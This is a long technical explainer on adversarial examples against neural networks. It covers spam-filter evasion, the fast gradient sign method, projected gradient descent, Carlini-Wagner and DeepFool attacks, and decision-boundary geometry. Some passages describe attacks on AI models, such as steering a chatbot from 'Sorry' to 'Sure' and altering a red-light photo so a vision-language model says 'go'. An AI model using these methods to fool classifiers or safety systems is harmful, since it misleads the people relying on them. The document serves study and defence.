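# Adversarial Examples: How Small, Unnoticed Changes to Text and Images Mislead Neural Networks

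## Inputs, activations and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer, although a person would not. The input can be a photograph, an email, a computer file or a prompt to a chatbot. The name dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and got the network to label the results "ostrich". AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest had started the rush into deep learning.

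"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes that make a network mislabel a photograph. For each photograph x and a chosen wrong label l, the search looked for the shortest vector r that made the network classify x + r as l. Over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The printed examples were chosen at random. On handwritten digits, the perturbations reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%, while random noise so heavy that people could hardly make out the digits still left 51% of the answers correct, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The perturbations often worked on other networks too, even ones trained on different data, which makes them hard to explain as a quirk of one training run.

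According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), the researchers wanted to see what a network had learned about objects and were not looking for a security flaw. They expected that changing one label to another would require visible changes to the background or to the object itself.

### Spam came first

Spammers had been doing something similar for years. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. It missed 94 of 481 spam emails. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, it missed all 481. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, it missed 408. A filter adjusted for the spammer's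 strategy missed only 93 of the emails with added words, but making that adjustment required knowing the strategy.

Real spammers know less about the filter, but Lowd and Meek found in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a spammer with no access to it could still get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. This worked when the added words were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them.

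Both kinds of filter were linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum, so it is easy to see which word to add. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 paper whose most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed that nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, could also be evaded. Their attack used the gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's score changes with each input. Their PDF detectors counted keywords, which an attacker can easily insert but not easily remove. Five to ten insertions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. The neural networks were harder to evade at first because their scores were almost flat over large regions,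 where the gradient gave no direction to follow. Adding a term that made the file more like legitimate files allowed many of the attacks to make progress again.

The weakness was already known in 2013, and Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep learning. The ostrich pictures were new in that people could not see the changes, whereas an email with thirty stray words at the bottom looks odd to anyone who opens it.

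### From pixels and words to an answer

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, x. For a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has separate brightness values for red, green and blue. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The next layer processes those activations in a similar way, and so on through the network.

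The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. AlexNet, for example, has 1,000 logits, one for each kind of object it can identify. The logit of answer i for input x is written f_i(x). Networks often convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This keeps the logits' order, so the answer with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

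Text needs an extra step before the first layer. A program called a tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "The food was wonderful" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training. After that, the process resembles the one for images. Layers turn embeddings into activations, but each token's activations also depend on those of other tokens, so adding "not" to the sentence can change the activations for "wonderful". A sentiment classifier might end in two logits, one for "positive" and one for "negative".

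A chatbot's language model outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, so it is also a classifier, with tens of thousands or more possible next tokens as its classes. After "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" should be the highest. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so a long reply is a series of classifications. If an attack changes an early token, say from "Sorry" to "Sure", every later step starts from different text. Chatbots often draw the next token at random, in proportion to the softmax probabilities. In that case, an attack changes the probability of an answer rather than guaranteeing a different one.

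### The margin and the boundary

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bus a logit of 12 for "bus" and 4 for "ostrich". The difference, f_i(x) − f_j(x), is the margin of answer i over answer j, here 8. An attack has to push this margin below zero to make the network answer "ostrich".

Two answers tie where the margin between them is zero. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between answers i and j as the set of all inputs x with f_i(x) = f_j(x). This boundary is usually a curve when the input has two numbers, and a surface with 150,527 dimensions when it has 150,528. Only the parts where i and j both score higher than every other answer affect the network's choice, since a tie for third place doesn't change which answer comes first.

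An image classified with a large margin can still be easy to attack, because the margin measures a difference in logits, while the attacker changes pixels. A margin of 8 means that the softmax probability of "bus" is about 3,000 times that of "ostrich". If the logits change steeply enough as the pixels change, a very small change to the image can reduce that margin to zero.

An untargeted attack succeeds when any other class scores higher than the original one. A targeted attack must make one chosen class score higher than all the others, as in the ostrich example, so the smallest change it needs is always at least as large as the smallest change needed for an untargeted attack on the same image.

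### How big is a small change?

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original input, x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. The network's answer, h(x), is the one with the highest logit. Under the most common definition, x + δ is an adversarial example if h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) and the size of δ is at most ε.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, and the two usual norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the image's 150,528 numbers by 8/255, or about 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 0.03 and its ℓ2 norm is about 12. If the attacker instead changes only one number, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. The first change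 is therefore about twelve times larger than the second by the ℓ2 norm but about thirty times smaller by the ℓ∞ norm, so a claim that a model resists perturbations "up to ε" means little unless the norm is given.

Researchers have also defined the attacker's problem in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Biggio and Roli argue that this is good for studying a network's sensitivity but is a poor test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just over the decision boundary. They propose limiting the size of the perturbation, letting the attacker raise the wrong answer's score as high as possible within that limit, and repeating this with larger limits to see how quickly accuracy falls.

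Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial perturbations as "intentionally worst-case". Testers can only try the attacks they have, and a better attack might succeed where those fail, so accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

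How close attackers get to the worst case depends on what they know. White-box access gives them the model's weights, so they can compute gradients. Attackers with black-box access can at best send inputs and see the outputs, but even that is very useful. Lowd and Meek started from a legitimate email and changed it into a spam email one word at a time until the filter blocked it. The last two versions differed by a single word and lay on either side of the decision boundary. They could then add dictionary words to the barely blocked version, one at a time, and keep every word that got it past the filter. Adding 30 words from a list made with a refined version of this method was enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

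An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues trained one on only 100 PDF files, labelled by the detector they were targeting, and evaded the real detector nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli add that even in a "zero knowledge" attack, the attacker knows at least what the system is for and what sort of input it takes.

### When the right answer changes too

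The definition above compares the model's new answer with its old one, regardless of whether either is correct. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions that were already in use in the literature. Let c(x) be the correct answer for x, and x′ the altered input.

| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The model's answer changes |
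| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the altered input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer is wrong for the original input |

The three conditions are equivalent if the model classified the original input correctly and the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider this approximately true for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

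It fails when the budget is large enough to change what the input is. Biggio and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits. Their plain attack on a picture of a "3" made the classifier answer "7" while the picture looked only faintly like a 7. The version that pulled the picture towards real 7s produced something like a blend of the two digits. If a person would now call the altered picture a 7, the classifier is right about it and has made no error-region mistake. The attack still counts as a success under the other two definitions.

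Diochnos and colleagues calculate the gap exactly in one example. Inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, and the correct answer is "yes" only if certain positions all hold a 1. Suppose there are ten such positions and the model has learned the rule perfectly. Changing its answer then takes about five bit flips on average. Its robustness is therefore limited under the prediction-change definition, even though no number of flips can make it wrong.

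A model can also learn a rule that is stricter than the true one. Suppose the true rule requires two positions, and the model's rule requires those two and 38 others. The model outputs "no" for almost every input, and it looks robust because changing its output takes about 20 flips. But on average, about one flip is enough to reach an input where the correct answer is "yes" and the model still outputs "no".

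For this reason, Diochnos and colleagues want the error-region definition to be the default. I think it is the most sensible definition in principle, but it requires someone to supply the correct answer for every altered input.

 In practice, image experiments usually keep ε small and go on using the original label.

### Why "small" is harder to define for text

Small changes are fairly easy to measure in images because pixel brightness varies in fine steps, a single step is invisible, and a norm adds the steps up. Tokens, however, are entries in a list, with nothing halfway between "good" and "great". Replacing a token replaces its whole embedding, so even the smallest edit is a jump. Someone with access to the model's internals could change an embedding slightly, but the result would generally not match any token, so nobody could type it.

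The obvious substitute is to count edits, in either tokens or characters, but these counts track meaning badly. "The flight is now boarding" and "The flight is not boarding" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings, while replacing "begin" with "start" changes every letter but hardly any of the meaning. The two counts can also disagree, since a single typo can make the tokenizer split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Some edits change only the characters' underlying codes and leave the visible text the same.

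Research on text attacks limits changes according to what the attacker wants to preserve. Dalvi and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per added word, a penalty per added character, and a penalty per synonym, reasoning that a spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer sells anything. None of these penalties guarantees that a reader won't notice the changes, whereas a small enough limit ε on pixel changes more or less guarantees this for images.

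The jumps also make it harder to search for an attack, because following the gradient leads to points that correspond to no real input. Biggio and colleagues suggested computing the gradient as if the input could vary smoothly, then choosing the permitted edit that aligns best with it.

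## How many tiny changes add up to a wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues could find invisible perturbations but not explain why they existed. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets among ordinary images, as densely as the rational numbers sit among the real numbers, and that deep networks have these pockets because they are so nonlinear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued instead that adversarial examples exist because the networks are too linear.

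### Adding up 150,528 small pushes

The argument begins with a linear classifier, whose score w·x is the sum of the inputs x_i times their weights w_i. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by raising every coordinate with a positive weight by ε and lowering every coordinate with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = ε sign(w), where sign(w) is a list of +1s and −1s. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

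w·δ = ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε·m·n,

where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many coordinates there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

The 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers, and the smallest step an ordinary image file allows is 1/255. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each number one step in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the margin of "bus" over "ostrich" and starts at 8, one step per number reduces it to about 2, and two steps make it negative.

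If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, about half of the changes raise the score, the other half lower it, and they almost cancel. The net change is typically 0.01 × 1/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation therefore changes the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as much, although both perturbations have the same size by either norm. To remove a margin of 8 with random signs, the attacker would typically have to move each pixel value by about twice the whole range from black to full brightness. This is why the networks of Szegedy and colleagues could still classify half of the digits correctly under very heavy noise.

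### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient supplies the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, J, which is the number that training tries to reduce. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a high loss means a bad answer. For a small perturbation,

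J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The last term is a weighted sum of the changes, with the gradient in the place of w. The best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is therefore

δ = ε sign(∇J(x)).

Software computes this gradient in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as training. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong label they want and subtracts ε sign(∇J) instead of adding it, which makes that label more probable.

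The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned "panda" a probability of 57.7%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures. After the attack, it assigned "gibbon" 99.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 (ε), which corresponds to its last bit.

The method works on most images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, which has larger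 photographs in 1,000 classes, for values of ε from 2 to 32 steps out of 255.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient at x describes the network only near x. After a large step it may point somewhere else, so attackers can do better by taking small steps and recomputing it each time. This is projected gradient descent, which for an ℓ∞ budget goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
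2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and keep the image with the highest loss.

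One round of stepping and projecting is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇J(x_t))), where Π is the projection. The attack is called projected gradient descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

This attack may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much that matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses were almost the same. There were no extreme outliers, though isolated higher peaks could still exist. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

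In a simple enough network, we can calculate the best possible perturbation and compare it with the one an attack finds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained two-layer linear networks. The first layer computes W_e·x, and class k's logit is the dot product of the result with a vector w_k. The perturbation of a given ℓ2 norm that most raises class k's logit relative to class j's points in the direction W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Random perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.

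Testers mainly use projected gradient descent to estimate robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and developers also use it to generate images for adversarial training. It also works on a model that answers in words. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, the attack alters a photograph of a red traffic light while PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, gets the fixed question "should I stop or go?" Instead of the usual loss, the attack directly reduces the margin of "stop" over "go":

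| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Margin of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | −4.2 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | −6.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | −7.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | −8.1 |

The answer flipped to "go" between steps 4 and 8. Most of the change came from lowering "stop", and the last four steps added little.

### The smallest perturbation that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen answer t. Their attack minimises

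‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ),

where f is the highest logit among the other answers minus the logit of t. Once t leads by a chosen amount κ, f stops falling. With κ = 0, the second term disappears as soon as t draws level, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, and Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to attack other models by transfer.

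The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged and fails. If it is too large, the attack crosses the decision boundary quickly but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

They also compared seven versions of f and found that the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst, which was the usual training loss. Versions based on softmax probabilities work less well because the target's probability, unlike its logit, is almost flat near the original image. In one case the average gradient was about a millionth there and about a half near the adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

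Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on 100% of the images they tried, so the defence had only made adversarial examples harder to find. Their attack is slow, but it is good for checking whether a defence that stops faster attacks has removed any adversarial examples.

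*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much quicker way to look for a small perturbation. It starts from the linear case, where the distance from an image to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of w, and the shortest path runs along w. For a deep network, the method computes the margin over each rival answer and the gradient of that margin, treats the network as linear, and steps to whichever boundary is nearest under that approximation. It repeats this from each new point until the answer changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to get clear of the boundary.

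The nearest boundary may not belong to the answer with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logit for "bus" is 3 higher than that for "truck" and 8 higher than that for "ostrich". If the gradient of the margin over "truck" has length 1 and the one over "ostrich" has length 4, dividing each margin by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 3 and 2, so DeepFool moves the image toward the "ostrich" boundary.

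Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations averaged 0.2% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method with ε set so that 90% of images were misclassified. This comparison slightly favors DeepFool because the sign method is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, but on smaller networks DeepFool's perturbations were still about two to three times smaller under that norm. DeepFool accepts any wrong answer and always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so its results are upper limits on the true distance to the nearest wrong answer.

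### How the layers magnify a change

Besides adding up over many pixels, a small change can grow as it passes through a deep network, because each layer can magnify the difference it receives from the previous one. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on this magnification. For each layer k, they found a number L_k such that changing the layer's input by r changes its output by at most L_k times the length of r. The function that replaces negative values with zero never enlarges a difference, so L_k is the most that the layer's weights can stretch any vector. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network, L = L_1 × L_2 × … × L_K.

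AlexNet's eight layers with weights have limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, ignoring the normalisation steps between some layers. So, as far as this calculation goes, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.001 could move the logits by hundreds.

A small change to the input almost certainly can't grow by the full product of the layers' limits, because the difference leaving each layer would have to point exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports experiments in which this product was well above the network's true limit. The product also grows exponentially with depth, and according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the slopes near a particular input may be much smaller. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small limits guarantee that there are no adversarial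 examples nearby, but large limits don't prove that there are any.

Measurements on real images are more informative. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) ran altered images through Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. At each layer, they measured how much the activations differed from those for the original image, relative to the size of the original activations, and averaged the results over 30 images. The difference caused by the adversarial perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was far larger than the difference caused by random noise, which the network did not amplify in the same way.

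Liao and colleagues first tried to clean up attacked images with a denoiser, a network trained to restore the original pixels. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255, the denoiser cut the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016. Yet the classifier's accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the classifier, and by the top layer it was nearly as large as the full attack's. When they instead trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's logits, accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the cleaned images differed from the originals by more than the attacked ones did. These results are good evidence that a perturbation's size in pixels is a poor guide to its effect in the higher layers, but weak evidence for the denoiser as a defence, because the attacks were not designed to get past it.

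*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an expert comparing a network's activations for an ordinary panda photograph with those for an adversarial version that the network classified as a monkey. The activations began to diverge at a middle layer. Units that responded to the panda's ear in the ordinary photograph did not respond to it in the altered one, and the expert suspected that activity in the same region also helped to produce the answer "monkey". These findings rest on one expert's interpretation of one image.

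The growth through layers fits the linear explanation. In a network whose only nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off. The weights in that sum come from multiplying the layers' weights together, so the gradient already includes the growth. Even untrained networks can have adversarial examples. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists several proofs that networks with random weights have them.

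### What the linear explanation gets right

If linearity is the cause, plain linear classifiers should be vulnerable too, and they are. A linear classifier with a 1.6% error rate at distinguishing 3s from 7s misclassified 99% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, a typical change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to make a linear digit classifier get every image wrong, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two small neural networks.

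Logits should also change in nearly straight lines as the perturbation grows. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits for one digit and found mostly straight lines with a few bends. The wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Carlini and Wagner checked 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. Along the straight path from the original image to the adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

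Linearity also helps explain why an image that fools one model often fools another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues created adversarial images using a neural network and tested them on two other models. When both the network and a linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples and so behaves much less linearly. That model's average confidence on its mistakes was also only 1.2%. Because networks learn similar weights, averaging several of them helps little. An ensemble of twelve had a 91.1% error rate when the attack targeted all of them, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. If the errors came from isolated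 regions unique to each network, averaging should have reduced them much more.

### Linear models that are hard to fool

The sum ε·m·n has a gap in it, which Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. More pixels allow a larger shift in the score, but they can also make the score itself larger. For a linear classifier, the attack reaches the boundary when

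ε = margin / (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|),

and both parts of this fraction can grow with n. In the bus example it is 8/1,505, or about 0.005, and it is small only because a margin of 8 is small for so many weights.

To test whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool, Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but fooling the classifier on 99% of them took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16. This shows that extra pixels alone don't necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. The experiment leaves open what happens when the extra pixels add new detail, because enlarging an image mostly repeats what neighbouring pixels already contain.

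They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave all the pixels on the right about the same weight. An image reaches the classifier's boundary when its right half turns grey, and by then a person can't tell the class either. The fraction above gives an ε of 0.5 for this problem, even though the classifier has 10,000 inputs.

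Something must make the weights large compared with the margin, and Tanay and Griffin argue that it is a tilted boundary. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly within that part while lying at a small angle to it, so that it passes very close to the images. Suppose an input has two numbers, the class depends on whether the first is positive, and the second is always almost zero. A classifier with weights (1, 0) puts the point (1, 0) at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 10) classifies ordinary inputs the same way, since the second number contributes almost nothing, but the distance is now 1/√101, or about 0.1. An attacker can cross the boundary by changing only the second number, which barely varies in the data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise would rarely move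 an input far in that direction.

In their experiments, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. With a strong penalty, the classifier did little more than choose the class whose average image was nearer. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted to fit more of the training images, and very small perturbations were enough to fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers followed the same pattern. Raising the penalty increased the change per pixel needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also increased the ordinary error rate from 7.4% to 20%.

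Tilting adds a missing part to the linear explanation of how thousands of small changes add up. It explains why the classifier gives weight to directions in which real images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin proved their results only for linear classifiers, and for deep networks they offered a picture rather than a proof. They noted that the visible smudges needed to fool a linear digit classifier look nothing like the invisible, noise-like patterns that fool GoogLeNet. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

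### Where a single step fails

Deep networks aren't truly linear. If they were, one fast gradient step would be enough to fool them, and a larger step would always do more damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some image collections, the fast gradient sign method couldn't fool a network on every image, even with a very large ε. Similarly, in the ImageNet results, the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% as ε increased sixteenfold.

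The clearest failures come from networks trained on images made by the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, these networks learned to handle such images but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The one-step attack produces a narrow set of perturbations, so a network can learn to recognise them without becoming more stable against others. Even a CIFAR-10 network trained against the iterative attack answered 56.1% of images correctly after one step but 45.8% after twenty, so a one-step test would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

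Mądry and colleagues also compared successful perturbations with the gradient at the original image. The two matched less closely as the budget grew, and some perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient. This is consistent with the straight lines that Carlini and Wagner measured, because those lines followed the path to an adversarial example that a long search had already found, and the gradient at the starting point may not reveal that path. For small budgets, the loss around an image was often close enough to linear that one step and many steps reached nearly the same place. The linear explanation is therefore most accurate for the smallest perturbations, which are also the ones people can't see.

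## How close the decision boundary lies and what shape it has

Where a network is nearly linear around an image, the nearest part of its decision boundary is nearly flat. A flat boundary can be extremely close to the image in one direction but far away in almost every other.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance r from an image, and let u be the unit vector that points straight at it. Moving a distance t along another unit vector v brings the image closer to the boundary by only t(v·u), so the image crosses when t = r/(v·u). If v is random, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The size of v·u is therefore typically about 1/√n, and the image has to travel about √n times r. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

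A CIFAR-10 image consists of n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a change in a random direction must be about √n ≈ 55 times as long as one in the best direction to cross a flat boundary. Random noise ten times as long as r would cross it less than once in 50 million tries. Aligned pixel changes have a larger effect than changes with random signs by the same factor, √n.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the √n rule also holds for boundaries that curve gently enough. They also studied a case between random noise and a full attack, in which the attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions but can combine them in the best possible way. The smallest perturbation that works is then about √(n/m) times r. If m is 1% of n, that is only about ten times r, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

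The rule fits real networks well. For four image classifiers, tested on 1,000 images each, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction for every m from n/4 down to n/100. Fawzi and colleagues also made an ImageNet classifier mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke using the shortest perturbation, random noise, and the best combination of ten random directions. The noise had to be roughly 400 times as long as the shortest perturbation and was plainly visible, while the combination was much harder to see. In another example, they built the perturbation entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The perturbed image looked the same as the original photograph, but the classifier classified it as a pineapple.

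### Fifty directions in which the boundary is near

Paiton and colleagues measured in how many directions the decision boundary lies close to an image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification while keeping pixel values within the valid range. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. They set a limit of 50 directions, and the search reached it for every image.

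The table gives the accuracy of two versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, under perturbations of fixed ℓ2 norm along the first or the tenth direction. On unaltered images, the ordinary version was 95.3% accurate and the adversarially trained version was 90.8% accurate.

| ℓ2 norm | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
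|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by about two steps out of 255. A change of this size in any of the first ten directions was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify every image. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. Perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one. The researchers based these two figures on their own impressions, not on an experiment with viewers.

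A linear classifier with ten classes couldn't produce this result. Each class has at most nine flat boundaries with the other classes, so after nine perpendicular directions, any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to every boundary. A real network's boundaries must bend, or consist of many pieces tilted at different angles, to be close to an input in 50 perpendicular directions.

The boundary was usually also close in the directions between these. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the directions and searched along each one until the network's answer changed. The distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly, though in a few cases it was much greater between two directions than along either. This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets. It also counts against a later suggestion that sharp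 spikes in the boundary cause them.

The greedy search settles on one direction before looking for the next, so it may miss shorter perturbations, and the distances are therefore upper limits. This hardly matters for the ordinary network, since a better search could only bring the nearest boundary closer, but the adversarially trained network may be easier to fool than it appears from the table. However, up to 60% of the random combinations for the ordinary network met the boundary only at impossible pixel values, and leaving these out probably makes the boundary look nearer than it is.

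The images are also tiny, and the two architectures tested, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, belong to the same family. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, so the number 50 doesn't hold in general.

### Which way the boundary bends

A curved surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A saddle, for example, bends upwards from front to back and downwards from side to side. Principal curvatures measure this bending along a set of perpendicular directions, including those where it is greatest and least. The size of each is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction, so a flat surface has principal curvatures of zero. The boundary for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 principal curvatures. Here, a positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image, and a negative one means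 that it bends away.

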